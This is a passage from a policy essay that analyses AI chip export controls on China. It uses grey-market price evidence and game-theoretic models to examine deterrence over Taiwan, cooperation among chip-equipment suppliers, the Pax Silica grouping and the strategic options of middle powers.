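The decision to relax restrictions on the H200 was a limited test of the argument that American controls drive China to substitute its own chips. If the controls were the main cause, relaxing them should have brought Chinese buyers back, but Beijing held up the purchases, as it had restricted imports of the H20 the year before. China now wants its own chip industry whether or not Washington sells, so relaxing the controls in 2026 would probably do little to slow substitution. The episode does not show whether the 2022 controls created that determination.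 Part of China's chip shortage is also Beijing's own choice, so American policy does not account for all of it.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is a poor measure of military danger. Ukraine's armed forces use models with only millions of parameters (adjustable numbers), about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. These models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin chips, which are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Someone in China has also assembled a dataset called *Zhousidun* for training a model to find radar and missile parts on American and allied destroyers. Export controls on data-centre chips would not prevent either of these activities.

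Gupta and Reddie add that Washington has never defined what military use it is trying to prevent, so officials can move the thresholds whenever commercial priorities change. The January 2026 limits support this, since the TPP limit of 21,000 falls between the H200 and Nvidia's next generation, and the rule includes no evidence that military danger begins there. The H800 illustrates a related problem, because Nvidia complied with the first rule by slowing the feature it could most easily spare.

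They are right that drones and target recognition need good data and cheap chips far more than a large data centre. But their examples are less relevant to the capabilities people have in mind when they talk about a decisive strategic advantage, such as crippling a country's infrastructure with cyberattacks or automating weapons research. Those would probably come from the most general models, which still take a great deal of compute to train and run. Whether compute is a good proxy therefore depends on which weapon a government fears. An outside state worried about Chinese drones should expect little from chip controls, while one worried about a Chinese lead in frontier AI has more reason to support them.

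### How much more AI costs China

The best evidence on cost comes from the grey market, because prices there show what Chinese buyers will pay for one more chip. Epoch estimates that resale prices are roughly one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In two cases for which it gives both prices, one reseller charged $103 million for chips worth $50 million (about 2.1 times as much), and another charged $230 million for chips worth $180 million (about 1.3 times).

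The average cost of compute in China has risen less than the price of smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute. If the rest had been bought at the ordinary price, the average cost would be 1.1 to 1.4 times what it would be without controls. This range is probably too low, since Chinese chips are less efficient and their makers may depend on subsidies.

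Up to the end of 2025, additional chips therefore probably cost about 1.3 to 2.1 times the uncontrolled price in orders of hundreds or thousands. A laboratory that wanted 100,000 of the newest chips in one place might not have been able to buy them in China at any price, and it would also have had no support from Nvidia.

No such range can be given for AI capability as a whole. Chips are only part of a developer's spending, so if they made up half of it, doubling their price would raise total costs by 50 percent. Better algorithms can also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and a chip shortage gives its engineers a reason to look for such algorithms. The price of chips may soon rise above the range, because Chinese companies that lose their rented computing under the November 2026 rule will have to compete for smuggled and domestic chips.

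## How compute controls change the choice between deterring and attacking

An outside state can help its ally by restricting chips, which makes the rival's arms more expensive, or by making the ally's own arms cheaper. The 2007 model of Chang, Potter and Sanders includes only the second kind of help. The extension below adds the first. It follows from the model's equations but does not appear in the paper.

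### A higher price for the rival's arms

In the original model, a unit of arms costs the rival 1. Suppose a control raises this to *c*. The rival's expected payoff from a war is then

p₂V₂ − cG₂.

Dividing by *c* gives p₂(V₂/c) − G₂, which is largest at the same amount of arms. The rival therefore behaves as if its arms still cost 1 and its prize had shrunk to V₂/c. Putting V₂/c in place of V₂ gives a deterrence threshold of

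M = (2γV₂/(cV₁))^(1/θ) − 1

and an attack threshold of

M = (γV₂/(2cV₁))^(1/θ) − 1.

In the base example, the prize is worth 1 to the ally and 3 to the rival, and deterring an attack on the ally takes a subsidy of 35. If *c* is 2, the rival acts as if the prize were worth 1.5, and the subsidy needed for deterrence falls to 3² − 1 = 8. Full deterrence then becomes the outside state's best choice at a stake of 18 instead of 72.

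If the rival holds the prize, the same control causes a war. The attack threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.75² − 1, or about −0.44, so the ally attacks without any subsidy. The rival could still deter the ally by buying 1 unit of arms, but this would now cost it 2 and leave it with 3 − 2 = 1. It does slightly better by buying only about 0.56 units and accepting a war, because it then keeps the prize three times out of four and ends up with about 1.13 on average.

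| Rival's unit cost (*c*) | Subsidy that deters an attack on the ally | Subsidy above which the ally attacks | Unaided ally's chance of taking the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 1.25 | 0 (stays at peace) |
| 1.2 | 24 | 0.56 | 0 (stays at peace) |
| 1.5 | 15 | 0 | 0 (on the edge of attacking) |
| 2 | 8 | attacks without one | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | attacks without one | 50% |
| 6 | 0 | attacks without one | 75% |

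When *c* is at most 1.5, the control makes protection take fewer resources, and the rival can still hold off an unaided ally. Above 1.5, whether the control helps keep the peace depends on who has the prize.

A compute control that doubles the rival's costs gives the ally the same odds as a subsidy of 3, which halves the ally's own costs, because the odds depend only on the ratio of the two sides' willingness to fight. The control leads to a smaller war, with each side buying half as many arms as under the subsidy. But total arms can fall even as war breaks out. Before the control, a rival that holds the prize has 1 unit of arms and the ally has none. Afterwards, they have 0.75 units between them and are at war.

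Retaliation changes the same ratio. If the rival responds to a *c* of 2 with mineral restrictions that make the ally's arms 50 percent more expensive, the deterrence threshold rises from 8 back to about 19 and the attack threshold rises to about 0.27. An unaided ally then stays at peace again. China's rare-earth controls could therefore restore some of the deterrent power that chip controls take away.

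An outside state also has less influence over an ally it helps through a compute control than over one it subsidizes. It can threaten to withhold a subsidy if the ally becomes reckless, but chip restrictions on China help Taiwan, Japan and India at the same time, and the outside state can't withdraw that help from only one of them. A control may embolden an ally without giving the outside state any new way to restrain it.

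The United States and China are closer to equals than the two sides in this example. Suppose each values the prize at 3. Without controls, neither can deter the other. If controls double China's unit cost, the United States can hold the prize in peace without help. But if China holds it, the United States attacks, and the controls raise its chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. Dutch or Japanese controls on China therefore do much more to keep the peace while American developers are ahead. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, the same controls would make an American attack on it more attractive.

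### From the price of chips to the cost of arming

Chips are only one of the things a state needs for an AI program or a war. Let *s* be compute's share of the total cost of arming before the control, and let *k* be the factor by which the price of compute rises. If the rival keeps using its inputs in the same proportions,

c = 1 + s(k − 1).

With a half share and a tripled price, therefore, *c* = 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. The grey-market evidence suggests a smaller rise, since additional chips in China probably cost about 1.3 to 2.1 times the uncontrolled price. With a half share, *c* would be between 1.15 and 1.55, and the deterrence threshold in the example would fall from 35 to between 26 and 14.

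Assuming fixed proportions is pessimistic for the rival, which may be able to hire more engineers and use fewer chips. Economists often assume that a buyer keeps spending the same share of its budget on each input as prices change, in which case *c* equals *k* raised to the power *s*. If chips take up half the budget and their price triples, *c* is √3, or about 1.73, and the deterrence threshold is 11 instead of 8.

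Better algorithms can also offset part of the control, because the thresholds depend on γ divided by *c*. If a shortage of chips led Chinese engineers to methods that made each unit of arms 30 percent more effective, a *c* of 2 would reduce the deterrence threshold only to about 14. If γ doubled, the same control would leave the thresholds where they were without it.

The value of *s*, compute's share of the cost, depends on the contest. It may be a half or more for a laboratory that trains large models, but it must be far smaller for an invasion fleet. If compute made up 2 percent of the cost of preparing a landing on Taiwan, tripling the price of compute would raise *c* only to 1.04, and the deterrence threshold would fall from 35 to about 32. The same chip rule can therefore greatly weaken China in a race for the most capable AI while barely affecting its ability to fight for Taiwan. This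 conclusion does not depend on the exact numbers, and anyone who defends chip controls as a way to protect Taiwan should explain which Chinese weapons they expect to become more expensive.

### Combining controls with aid

Controls cost the states that impose them money, because enforcement has to be funded and companies lose sales. Suppose controls that cost an outside state N raise the rival's unit cost to (1 + N)^θ, so that they have the same diminishing returns as subsidies. Economists have modelled arms embargoes against rebels the same way. Controls alone would then deter an attack only if N were at least 35, the same amount a subsidy would need.

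Using both tools costs less than using one alone. Deterrence in the example requires (1 + M)(1 + N) to reach 36, which costs the outside state least when it spends 5 on each tool, or 10 in all, instead of 35 on one. Making a peaceful ally attack requires the product to exceed 2.25, which takes 0.5 on each, or 1 in all, instead of 1.25 on one. Combining the tools therefore cuts the cost of deterrence by more than two-thirds but the cost of an attack by only a fifth, because diminishing returns matter most when the outside state must spend a lot to reach its goal. The saving would be smaller if one of the tools worked badly, but a state that wants to protect a weak ally has a good reason to use both.

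The outside state in this model wants its ally to have the prize, whereas Siqueira (2003), in *Conflict and third-party intervention*, considers a third party that wants to reduce the overall level of conflict. Siqueira stresses that the third party must count the indirect effects of its policy as well as the direct ones, and the base example shows how large the indirect effects can be. When the unaided ally holds the prize, it has 1/12 of a unit of arms and the rival has 5/12. If *c* rose to 2 and the ally kept its arms the same, the rival would cut its own to about 0.27 units. But the ally doubles its arms because they have become more useful, and the rival then restores some of its own. They end up with 1/6 and 1/3 of a unit, so the total is still half a unit. The control has doubled the ally's chance of keeping the prize without reducing the amount of fighting.

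*Sanctions and Civil Conflict* (Gershenson, 2001) presents a model in which weak sanctions can hurt the side they are meant to help, while strong ones leave it better off. The extended 2007 model does not reproduce that harm, because the ally's expected payoff never falls as *c* rises. It does produce a similar harm to an outside state that suffers from war. Suppose the rival holds the prize, the outside state's stake is 36, and any war would cost it 10. A *c* of 2 gives the unaided ally a 25 percent chance of taking the prize, which is worth 9 to the outside state, so the outside state loses 1 on average. A *c* of 3 raises the chance to 50 percent, which is worth 18, so the outside state gains 8 on average. Meirowitz and colleagues found a comparable danger in moderate price rises when they modelled secret arming. These three models do not prove that weak chip controls are dangerous, but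 because their mechanisms differ, together they give reason not to assume that a weak control is simply a safer version of a strong one.

Grillo and Nicolò (2022), in *Learning it the hard way*, study a third country that can use both economic sanctions and military aid to help a state under threat. In their model, nobody, including the attacker, knows how strong the attacker is, and a war reveals something about its strength. The third country fears that an attacker that becomes confident will demand more in future. Sanctions are public and costly, and make it more likely that a moderate leader will replace the aggressive one, but they do not change who wins the war. Aid is secret and almost free, and it improves the defender's odds of winning.

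Aid to the defender has a drawback that the 2007 model leaves out, which is that an attacker that wins despite the aid becomes more confident of its own strength. In an invented example, the attacker is equally likely to be strong or weak. Without aid, a strong attacker wins 80 percent of the time and a weak one 40 percent, so an attacker that wins can be 67 percent sure that it is strong. If aid reduces those chances of winning to 60 and 10 percent, the attacker wins less often, but a win makes it 86 percent sure. Grillo and Nicolò give the example of the Bolsheviks, who became bolder after winning the Russian civil war against an army with foreign support.

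The third country therefore does one of three things. If war would be costly enough for the attacker, it promises enough aid to deter an attack. If deterrence is impossible and the defender would surrender without help, it sends no aid and imposes moderate sanctions, since the attacker learns nothing about its strength when the defender surrenders. If the defender would fight even without help, it sends aid and imposes heavier sanctions to guard against an attacker emboldened by victory. Sanctions and aid rise together in this model, as in the calculation above, but for a different reason.

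Chip controls fit the model imperfectly. Washington intends them to reduce China's technical and military strength, and nobody expects them to bring down the Chinese government. If they did weaken China's forces, they would have the same drawback as aid, because a Chinese victory despite them would be a more convincing sign of strength.

### Acting before the controls bite

The 2007 model does not account for delays, so arms become more expensive as soon as a control begins. In reality, chips already in Chinese data centres keep working, as do missiles already in Chinese depots. Grillo and Nicolò assume that sanctions weaken a country's industry in the long run but have little effect on its military capability in the short run. If that is true of chip controls, *c* is close to 1 when a control begins and reaches 2 only years later.

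Because of this delay, controls don't reduce the cost of deterrence in their first years. Suppose an outside state is paying 35 to protect its ally and cuts the subsidy to 8 on the day it announces a control. A subsidy of 8 will be enough when *c* reaches 2, but until then the rival can still arm at the old price, so it attacks immediately and has an even chance of taking the prize. The outside state therefore has to keep paying 35 until the control has taken effect.

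A rival that expects to weaken also has the usual motive for preventive war. Unlike most declining states, however, the target of a chip control may expect to recover once it can make its own chips. Suppose the rival values a prize at 100 and would suffer losses worth 45 in a war. Its chance of winning is 60 percent today, 40 percent while the control weakens it, and 70 percent after it has replaced the foreign chips. An attack is therefore worth 15 today, −5 while the control weakens it, and 25 after replacement, but the rival discounts future gains by 10 percent a year.

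If substitution takes three years, waiting is worth 25 × 0.9³, or about 18, and the rival waits. If it takes eight years, waiting is worth about 11, and the rival attacks now. The rival is indifferent between the two when substitution takes just under five years. A stricter control that delays substitution can therefore lead a rival that would have waited to attack now. A rival that waits still plans to attack later with better odds, but the outside state has three years to arm its ally.

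Continued trade makes waiting more attractive. If the rival in the eight-year case also earned 2 a year from trade that a war would end, waiting would be worth about 21, and the rival would not attack now. Gershenson similarly concludes that sanctions are more likely to succeed if the target can expect a positive income when it complies. This supports allowing some licensed sales of ordinary chips and stating clearly what the rival must do to be allowed more. But the chips sold in the meantime may improve the rival's later odds, so the outside state must judge whether a lower risk of war now justifies facing a stronger opponent later.

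Japan in 1941 is the usual example of an embargo that brought a war forward. In July the United States froze Japanese assets, which soon cut off American oil, and in December Japan attacked Pearl Harbor while it still had fuel in reserve. Japan was already fighting in China, so the embargo was not the only cause. Oil was also more urgent than chips are, because a navy has to keep replacing the fuel it burns, while a processor can run for years.

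China has so far behaved more like a rival that expects to substitute its own chips. In the four years after the first American rule of October 2022, it did not attack Taiwan, and it built up its own chipmakers and held up purchases of Nvidia processors that Washington was willing to sell. A China that never intended to attack would have done the same, so this record is weak evidence of how it would respond to a much tighter control. The danger would be greatest if a control was announced well before it took effect, Beijing expected it to be severe and lasting, and Chinese leaders already thought they could win a war over Taiwan.

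### Whether chips protect Taiwan

People who think Taiwan's chips protect the island usually argue both that China would not risk losing them and that other states would fight to keep them. Critics of the controls add that cutting China off from the most advanced chips has removed its reason for restraint.

A simple calculation supports the critics. Suppose that conquering Taiwan would be worth 20 to China after its military losses, but that a war would also end a supply of Taiwanese chips worth 30. China would lose 10 by attacking, so it stays at peace. If controls have already reduced the value of that supply to 5, China would gain 15 by attacking. The controls then preserve the peace only if they also reduce the value of conquest, after military losses, by at least 15. The controls are unlikely to do that soon, because compute is probably a small part of the cost of an invasion.

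The argument is stronger if Chinese leaders care about their position relative to America. A war that destroyed the factories would hurt American developers badly, but it would hurt China less if China already relied on Huawei and SMIC. The factories could then become a reason to attack even if China had no hope of running them.

Several facts weaken this case. American controls cover advanced processors and leave China free to buy most of the ordinary chips that go into phones, cars and appliances. A war would also disrupt shipping and China's exports, whoever made its processors. Chinese companies still smuggle and rent many chips made by TSMC, so China depends on Taiwan more than one would expect from the rules. Better enforcement would reduce that dependence and whatever restraint it provides.

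It is doubtful that this restrains Beijing much. Beijing claimed Taiwan but did not invade it for decades before TSMC was founded in 1987, so both the claim and the restraint began for reasons other than chips. Beijing's delay in buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, is more direct evidence. A government that voluntarily gives up such chips in peacetime is unlikely to call off a war for fear of losing them. The risk of losing ordinary chips may restrain it more, because a sudden shortage would stop factories across China.

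Seizing TSMC would be a poor way for China to replace the compute it loses to the controls. TSMC's factories would be much harder to capture in working order than an oilfield, because they need Dutch lithography machines, Japanese materials and regular servicing by foreign engineers. The deliveries and servicing would probably stop after an invasion.

### Whether other states would fight for the factories

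A resource can attract both an attacker and a protector. *Third-party interest, resource value, and the likelihood of conflict* (Battiston, Bizzarri and Franceschin, 2025) models an aggressor that may attack a resource holder and a powerful third party that has access to the resource. If the aggressor attacks and the third party stays out, the aggressor wins with probability *p* and the third party loses its access. If the third party intervenes, the aggressor certainly loses. War would cost each of them a random amount, which both learn before they act.

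The third party intervenes if its war losses are below *p* times the value of the resource, and the aggressor wants to attack under the same condition. War therefore happens only when the aggressor's losses would be low and the third party's high. If each loss is equally likely to be any value from 0 to L, a resource of value *v* leads to war with probability

(pv/L)(1 − pv/L).

This probability first rises with the value of the resource and then falls, because a resource of little value is not worth stealing and the third party is almost certain to fight over a very valuable one. The table uses *p* = 1/2 and L = 100. Its last two rows extend the model by giving the resource a different value for each side.

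| Value to the aggressor | Value to the third party | Chance that the aggressor would attack if unopposed | Chance that the third party would intervene | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 160 | 160 | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| 160 | 80 | 80% | 40% | 48% |
| 40 | 160 | 20% | 80% | 4% |

This is the best formal argument that chips protect Taiwan. If the chips are valuable enough to the United States, China expects the United States to intervene and does not attack. In the fourth row, American companies can buy half the chips they need from factories in America, which would make Taiwan's chips worth less to Washington and triple the chance of war. Taiwan therefore has an interest in keeping its most advanced factories at home. In the last row, war is very unlikely because the aggressor gains little from conquest, perhaps because it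 could not operate the factories.

Compute controls give China more reason to seize Taiwan's chip factories, provided it could run them. It gains little from seizing them while it can buy the chips, but more once it cannot, which moves it up from the last row towards the third. The United States has the same interest in the chips as before, so nothing offsets the change.

Battiston and colleagues also analyse a third party that can choose either side. It tends to support the resource holder when the resource is valuable, partly because wealth makes the holder stronger and the third party prefers to back a likely winner. If the third party could instead buy from whoever won, it would still have a reason to prevent a war that destroyed a large enough share of the resource. The second case fits chip factories, which would be unlikely to survive nearby fighting.

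But fragility also makes intervention less useful. Suppose the chips are worth 160 to both sides, and that an American intervention would save Taiwan but destroy 40 percent of their value. The United States would keep 96 by fighting and an average of 80 by staying out, since Taiwan has an even chance of surviving alone. Washington would fight only if its war losses were below 16, so the chance of intervention falls from 80 percent to 16 percent, and the chance of war rises from 16 percent to about 67 percent. The calculation assumes that a war without American forces would leave the factories intact, which overstates the value of staying out. Even so, chips are a much less reliable protection if the fighting would destroy them.

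The evidence for the model comes from other resources. The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler found that as a country depends more on exports of raw materials, civil war first becomes more likely and then less likely. The model is a possible explanation for this pattern. Battiston and colleagues report "suggestive evidence" of the same pattern among countries under American influence. Most of these wars involved no great power that could hit back at the protector. The assumption that the third party always wins is the weakest part of the comparison, because an intervention against China could fail or lead to a nuclear war.

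American allies have given little sign that they would fight for Taiwan. *Target Taiwan* (Goldstein, 2025), an analysis for Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, assesses what each could do against an all-out Chinese attack. Goldstein thinks that Australia may be willing to fight but lacks the capacity, that South Korea is unwilling despite having the capacity, and that Europe would send only token forces. Japan comes closest to having both the will and the capacity, but he expects it to let American forces use its bases and keep its own forces out of the fighting. These are judgements about future governments, and Japan could quickly change its position if China attacked American bases there.

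If Goldstein is right, depending on Taiwan's chip industry does not make a state willing to defend it. South Korea and Japan would both suffer heavily if a war stopped TSMC's production, but both are within range of Chinese missiles. In the resource model, they value the chips highly but would lose even more by fighting, and states in that position stay out.

The United States is the only outside state whose intervention could plausibly decide such a war, and chips are one of several reasons it might have for fighting. American policy can remove that reason by moving chip production out of Taiwan. Taiwan has more control over its own readiness to fight. In Grillo and Nicolò's model, a defender that would resist even without help receives aid when deterrence fails, while one that would surrender does not. By that logic, a Taiwanese government that wanted outside support would do better to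 convince Washington that its army would hold out than to rely on its chip factories.

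## Why supplier states and middle powers join, resist or sell

Most American allies would probably stay out of a war over Taiwan, but several of them sell things that China's AI program needs. The choice they are more likely to face is whether to keep selling. A government that restricts sales costs its companies revenue and may face retaliation. Any security gain is shared with every other state that fears China, and it is lost if another supplier makes the sales instead.

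### Two suppliers and one customer

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries sell the same kind of machine to a rival. Each earns 20 from these sales and would suffer retaliation worth 10 if it stopped. If both stop, the rival's AI program slows, which is worth 40 to each supplier, so each ends up 10 better off than if both had kept selling. If only one stops, the rival buys from the other and its program doesn't slow. The table shows one supplier's payoff, which depends partly on how many of the other's orders it can pick up if the other stops selling.

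| This supplier's choice | The other restricts | The other sells |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 10 | −30 |
| Sell, picking up orders worth 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Sell, picking up orders worth 15 | 15 | 0 |

If the extra orders are worth 5, each supplier wants to restrict as long as the other does too. But both may go on selling for years because each is waiting for the other to restrict first. Restricting is the better choice only for a supplier that thinks the chance of the other joining in is at least 6/7 (about 86 percent). If the extra orders are worth 15, selling is better whatever the other supplier does, so both sell and get 0, although they could have had 10 each if both had restricted.

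An outside state that wants the restrictions, such as the United States, can offer suppliers money or threaten them with penalties. When the extra orders are worth 15, a payment of more than 5 for restricting, or a penalty of more than 5 for selling, is enough to stop either supplier from abandoning a joint restriction. The payment or penalty must exceed 30 to persuade one supplier to restrict while the other still sells.

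When the extra orders are worth only 5, the United States could spend less by promising slightly more than 30 to any supplier that ends up restricting alone. Both suppliers would then restrict, so the United States would never have to pay. The promise fails when the orders are worth 15, because each supplier would still want to sell while the other restricted.

The rival can also make threats. If it raises its retaliation from 10 to 25, a joint restriction leaves each supplier with −5, and the American penalty for selling must be more than 20 to deter a sale. The rival also has the easier task because it needs to frighten only one of the two suppliers.

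Now suppose the two countries sell different parts and the rival needs both, so either supplier can slow the program alone. The one that restricts gets 40 − 30 = 10, and the other gets 40 if the rival keeps buying its part. Each would restrict if it knew the other wouldn't, but each would prefer that the other do it, which is free-riding in the strict sense. If they choose independently and at random, with odds that leave neither a better option, each restricts a quarter of the time, and neither does 56 percent of the time. The supplier that keeps selling could solve this with a side payment of 15 to the other, leaving both with 25.

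Microwave Journal's *Chips, Power and Geopolitics* counts more than 500 stages in making a chip. No country can perform them all, so several states could each hold up production. But at some stages, two or more countries sell close substitutes.

### What the suppliers have done

The Netherlands has no competitor in extreme ultraviolet lithography, but Japan's Nikon also makes the older immersion machines. The Dutch and Japanese licence rules of 2023 came within two months of each other, after talks with Washington. This timing fits the example, in which neither supplier wants to move first.

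Besides the American threats over parts and the Match Act, the Dutch government has to consider ASML's Chinese revenue and China's ability to hurt Dutch interests well beyond lithography. In September 2025 the government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, which left European carmakers short of simple chips, and in November the government suspended its order. The dispute concerned ownership rather than export controls, but Dutch ministers will remember it when they consider stricter licence rules.

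Japan has faced more direct threats over equipment. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had warned of severe economic retaliation if Japan tightened its restrictions further, and that Toyota feared losing access to minerals. Japan kept its existing controls. It relies on American forces for its defence, which gives Washington influence that Beijing cannot easily match with trade threats.

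South Korea earns too much from chips to give them up easily. Its chip exports rose 22.2 percent in 2025 to a record $173.4 billion, according to 9DASHLINE's *From strategic upgrading to sovereign AI*. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large memory factories in China and need American permission to bring in some of the equipment. In 2023, when Beijing was considering a ban on the American memory maker Micron, Washington worried that an ally would become the second seller, and the White House reportedly asked Seoul to stop the two companies from taking any sales Micron lost.

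American rules already cover Korean high-bandwidth memory, so part of the decision is out of Seoul's hands, and it can tell Beijing that it had no choice. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India as states that delay and hedge, align with a superpower only on some issues, and mediate between competing systems of rules. Delay makes sense for a supplier that expects either superpower to change its policy within a year, as Washington did with the H20 and H200 chips.

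Asia Times ranks Taiwan's position in the supply chain as the strongest, but Taiwan has little freedom to use it against Washington, which supplies its weapons. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export blacklist. Beijing's threats against Taiwan extend to invasion, unlike its threats against the other states, and Taiwan would face that threat whatever it did about chips.

The Gulf states host computers and supply money and energy. The United Arab Emirates was the first foreign partner in Stargate, a large American data-centre project led by OpenAI. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes this as alignment from a position of strength, in which the UAE gave up hopes of full independence for privileged access to American models. The UAE also had to distance itself from China. G42, the main Emirati AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested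 $1.5 billion in it in 2024. The National (2026) reported that after Iran's strikes on data centres in the Emirates, Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the country's "courage" and said that a bilateral AI Acceleration Partnership had become more meaningful. But the Gulf's leverage is weaker than it looks because other countries can also offer land and power.

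The United States made it harder for other supplier states to accept its request to restrict sales to China when it allowed Nvidia's H200 chip to be sold there. U.S. officials can argue that lithography machines matter more than chips in the long run, but Dutch or Korean officials may reasonably ask why their companies should give up revenue that Nvidia is allowed to earn.

### Pax Silica

The United States is trying to organise these suppliers through Pax Silica, the group it leads on AI supply chains. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE became the eighth and ninth, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). By August 2026, the group's declaration had 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a looser statement on access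 to AI.

The founding declaration that accompanies Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) commits its signatories to very little. They "understand the importance" of cooperating to enforce their respective policies on sensitive technology, and will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration contains no common list of restricted goods, no compensation for a member that loses sales, and no penalty for one that undercuts the others. In the two-supplier example, such a declaration could make each side somewhat more confident that the other will restrict, but it could not keep both sides restricting if the orders to be gained were worth 15.

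Ten governments went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed the San Francisco Declaration. *Secure Foundations* (Tulsa Today, 2026) reports that they called the protection of sensitive technologies a shared endeavour and agreed to set up working groups. The five proposed groups include one on supply-chain cooperation and one on security and resilience. The signatories included Japan, South Korea, Qatar and the UAE, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, the states with the most control over lithography and processors.

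Neither the Netherlands' absence nor Taiwan's proves resistance. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica itself by April 2026, according to Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, which also reports that Taiwan supports the group. Taiwan has had only guest status, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*. A likely reason is that few governments recognise it as a state.

The European Union joined Pax Silica on 25 June 2026, although France had opposed this at first. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the signature came shortly after a package of measures for technological sovereignty, including a second Chips Act. Europe joined an American group and prepared to depend less on America in the same month. These aims are compatible as long as Washington accepts them, but it is doubtful that it will.

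A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August and discussed by Brookings, describes the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that signatories cannot combine with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." The immediate target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but the wording is broad enough to also cover a purely European and Asian group. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department had sent the letter.

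### When small states gain from being courted

A superpower that wants members has to offer them something. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, the Philippines joined Pax Silica on 16 April 2026, and the same day the State Department outlined plans for a 16.2-square-kilometre economic security zone there, the group's first infrastructure project. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence* (Kikuchi and Liu, 2023) studies when competition between superpowers produces such offers.

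Their model places every country on a line from 0 to 1, which represents political orientation. An established superpower sits at 0 and a rising one at 1. Each can found a club that provides a shared benefit to members only, such as a payments network or, by extension, a trusted supply of chips. The established power moves first and chooses a point on the line for its club. A point far from its own position means rules that suit other countries better than itself. When all countries are the same size, a small country that joins gets

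*g*(1 − *d*) − 1/*N*.

Here *d* is its distance from the club's position, *g* is how much it depends on that superpower, and *N* is the number of members, including the superpower, that split the bill equally. The superpower's payoff uses the same formula with *g* = 1.

Suppose three small countries are at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and *g* is 1/2. Without a competitor, the established power would put its club at 1/4, all three countries would join, and its payoff would be 1 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. But if it chose 1/4 while competing with a rising power, the rising power would found a club at 1/2 and all three would move to it. The established power therefore chooses 1/2 itself. It keeps all three members and shuts out the rising power, but its payoff falls to 1/4.

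The table gives the small countries' payoffs, calculated from the model's formulas. Kikuchi and Liu do not work out the two columns where *g* = 1 for this three-country case.

| Country's position | *g* = 1/2, one superpower | *g* = 1/2, two superpowers | *g* = 1, one superpower | *g* = 1, two superpowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 1/2 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
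| 3/4 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

At moderate dependence, the country in the middle doubles its payoff, and the one farthest from the established power also gains. The loyal neighbour of the established power, which has changed the rules to please others, loses half its payoff. Japan and Britain have more reason to worry about this than India or the United Arab Emirates do.

When small states depend heavily on the superpowers' goods, neither superpower makes concessions. Each keeps its club at its own position, and the country at 3/4 joins the rising power. The other two countries are worse off than with a single superpower because fewer members share the costs. A small state therefore gains most from being courted when it needs the superpowers' goods enough to join a club but could still do without them. If small states depend much more on one superpower than on the other, the weaker superpower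 has to make concessions while the stronger one makes none.

Kikuchi and Liu also simulate the American and Chinese clubs with data on 145 countries, using a democracy index to measure position and trade shares to measure dependence. China's simulated club has more members than the American one from 2017 onwards, but the American club's members have a much larger combined GDP. Missing trade data for earlier years exaggerate China's growth. Trade shares are also a poor guide to AI, where most countries depend far more on American chips than their overall trade would suggest, so the United States may have little need to make concessions within Pax Silica.

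The model lets a country join only one club, and Kikuchi and Liu note that the established power would lose its first-mover advantage if countries could join both. Kazakhstan has joined both the American and Chinese groups. The draft State Department letter looks like an attempt to make real countries choose only one. In the model, small countries also never look ahead. A real government might hold out if it expected a better offer next year, which is another reason to hedge.

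### Six strategies for middle powers

The simplest strategy, which *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the "Vassal's Wager", is to back one superpower and hope it prevails. The wager succeeds only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a catastrophic war with its rival. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. The strongest argument for the wager is that it brings benefits long before any of this happens. Chatham House mentions speed and stability, and a treaty ally also gets military protection.

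Suppose a superpower that won the AI race would respect the sovereignty of its own ally 70 percent of the time, of a neutral state 50 percent and of its rival's ally 20 percent. Joining one side would then protect a state's sovereignty better than neutrality only if that side had more than a 60 percent chance of winning. The risks of war and of losing control of AI lower the value of both choices, but they do not change this threshold unless the ally's help makes the race more dangerous.

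A second approach is to exchange support for guaranteed access to AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the United States needs its allies' help to beat China, and that the allies should demand commercial and military access to the best American models in return. They could host secure data centres, invest in the leading companies, and adopt AI so widely that cutting them off would hurt the sellers. Much of the value of AI might then stay outside the United States, because turning a model into income requires factories, skilled workers and customers.

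Guarantees of access to American AI are hard to enforce. No contract protected foreign users when an American directive led Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. Forethought's most drastic remedy is a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. It is hard to imagine an American president agreeing to that, or an ally using the switch against the country that protects it.

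Forethought also suggests asking for superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries, an idea close to Patell and Guest's proposal for model specifications. Forethought says a truly binding version would require America to permanently hand over military and political power to AI. Milder versions, such as letting allies inspect the specifications of models that the American government uses, look more realistic but guarantee less.

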